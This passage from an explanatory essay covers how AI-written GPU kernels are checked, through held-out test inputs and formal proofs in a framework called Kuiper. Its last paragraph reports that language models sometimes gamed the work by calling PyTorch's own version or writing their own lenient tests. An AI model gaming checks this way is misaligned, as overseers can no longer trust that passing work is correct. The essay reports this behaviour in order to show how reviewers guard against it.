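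*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) distinguishes kernels written for the test's input shapes from kernels that are correct only for its input values. KernelBench shows the model both the shapes and how the values are generated. Writing a kernel for one shape is a normal way to make it faster, as long as the program uses the kernel only for that shape. Code that is correct only for the test's values has no such justification, and changing the distribution of the inputs would reveal the error.

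The same reasoning applies to a person who deliberately alters a kernel and can run the public tests as often as they like. Passing those tests is then only weak evidence that the kernel is correct. Reviewers can get much stronger evidence by testing the final version on private inputs that the person couldn't see or query, and reporting only whether it passed.

Hammond and colleagues expect AI to produce more kernels than people can review, and they call for an automated process that doesn't need human review. Their results suggest that such a process would regularly need new test inputs.

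### Kernels with proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input instead of a sample. Martínez and Sorensen had language models write kernels for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level using Kuiper, a programming framework that checks proofs and then converts the code to CUDA.

For each kernel, Kuiper checks that the code never accesses memory it shouldn't, that parallel threads don't interfere, and that the result matches a specification. For simple operators such as ReLU, the specification requires the exact floating-point result. The paper's text lists 14 exact specifications, though its appendix marks 22. For other operators, including matrix multiplication and softmax, the proof shows that the kernel would compute the right function if its arithmetic were exact.

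Such a proof would rule out a softmax kernel that returned only zeros, a matrix kernel that lost its running total, and a kernel that computed a different function for a few rare inputs. It would not limit rounding error. The textbook matrix multiplication that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 and the more accurate version both satisfy the same specification. A kernel with the rounding bias that ruined GPT-2 training could also satisfy such a specification, so AI-written kernels still need numerical tests, ideally against float64.

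The proofs also depend on the specification, the proof checker and the CUDA compiler. Some steps about which parts of the GPU can access which data still lack proofs, and the kernels are slower than hand-tuned ones. Early in the project, the models sometimes avoided the work by calling PyTorch's own version or writing their own lenient tests. Martínez and Sorensen banned this, scanned the code for unproved assumptions and had a person review every solution. A specification is usually much shorter than the kernel it describes, which makes the review easier, but the reviewer still has to confirm that it describes the intended function.
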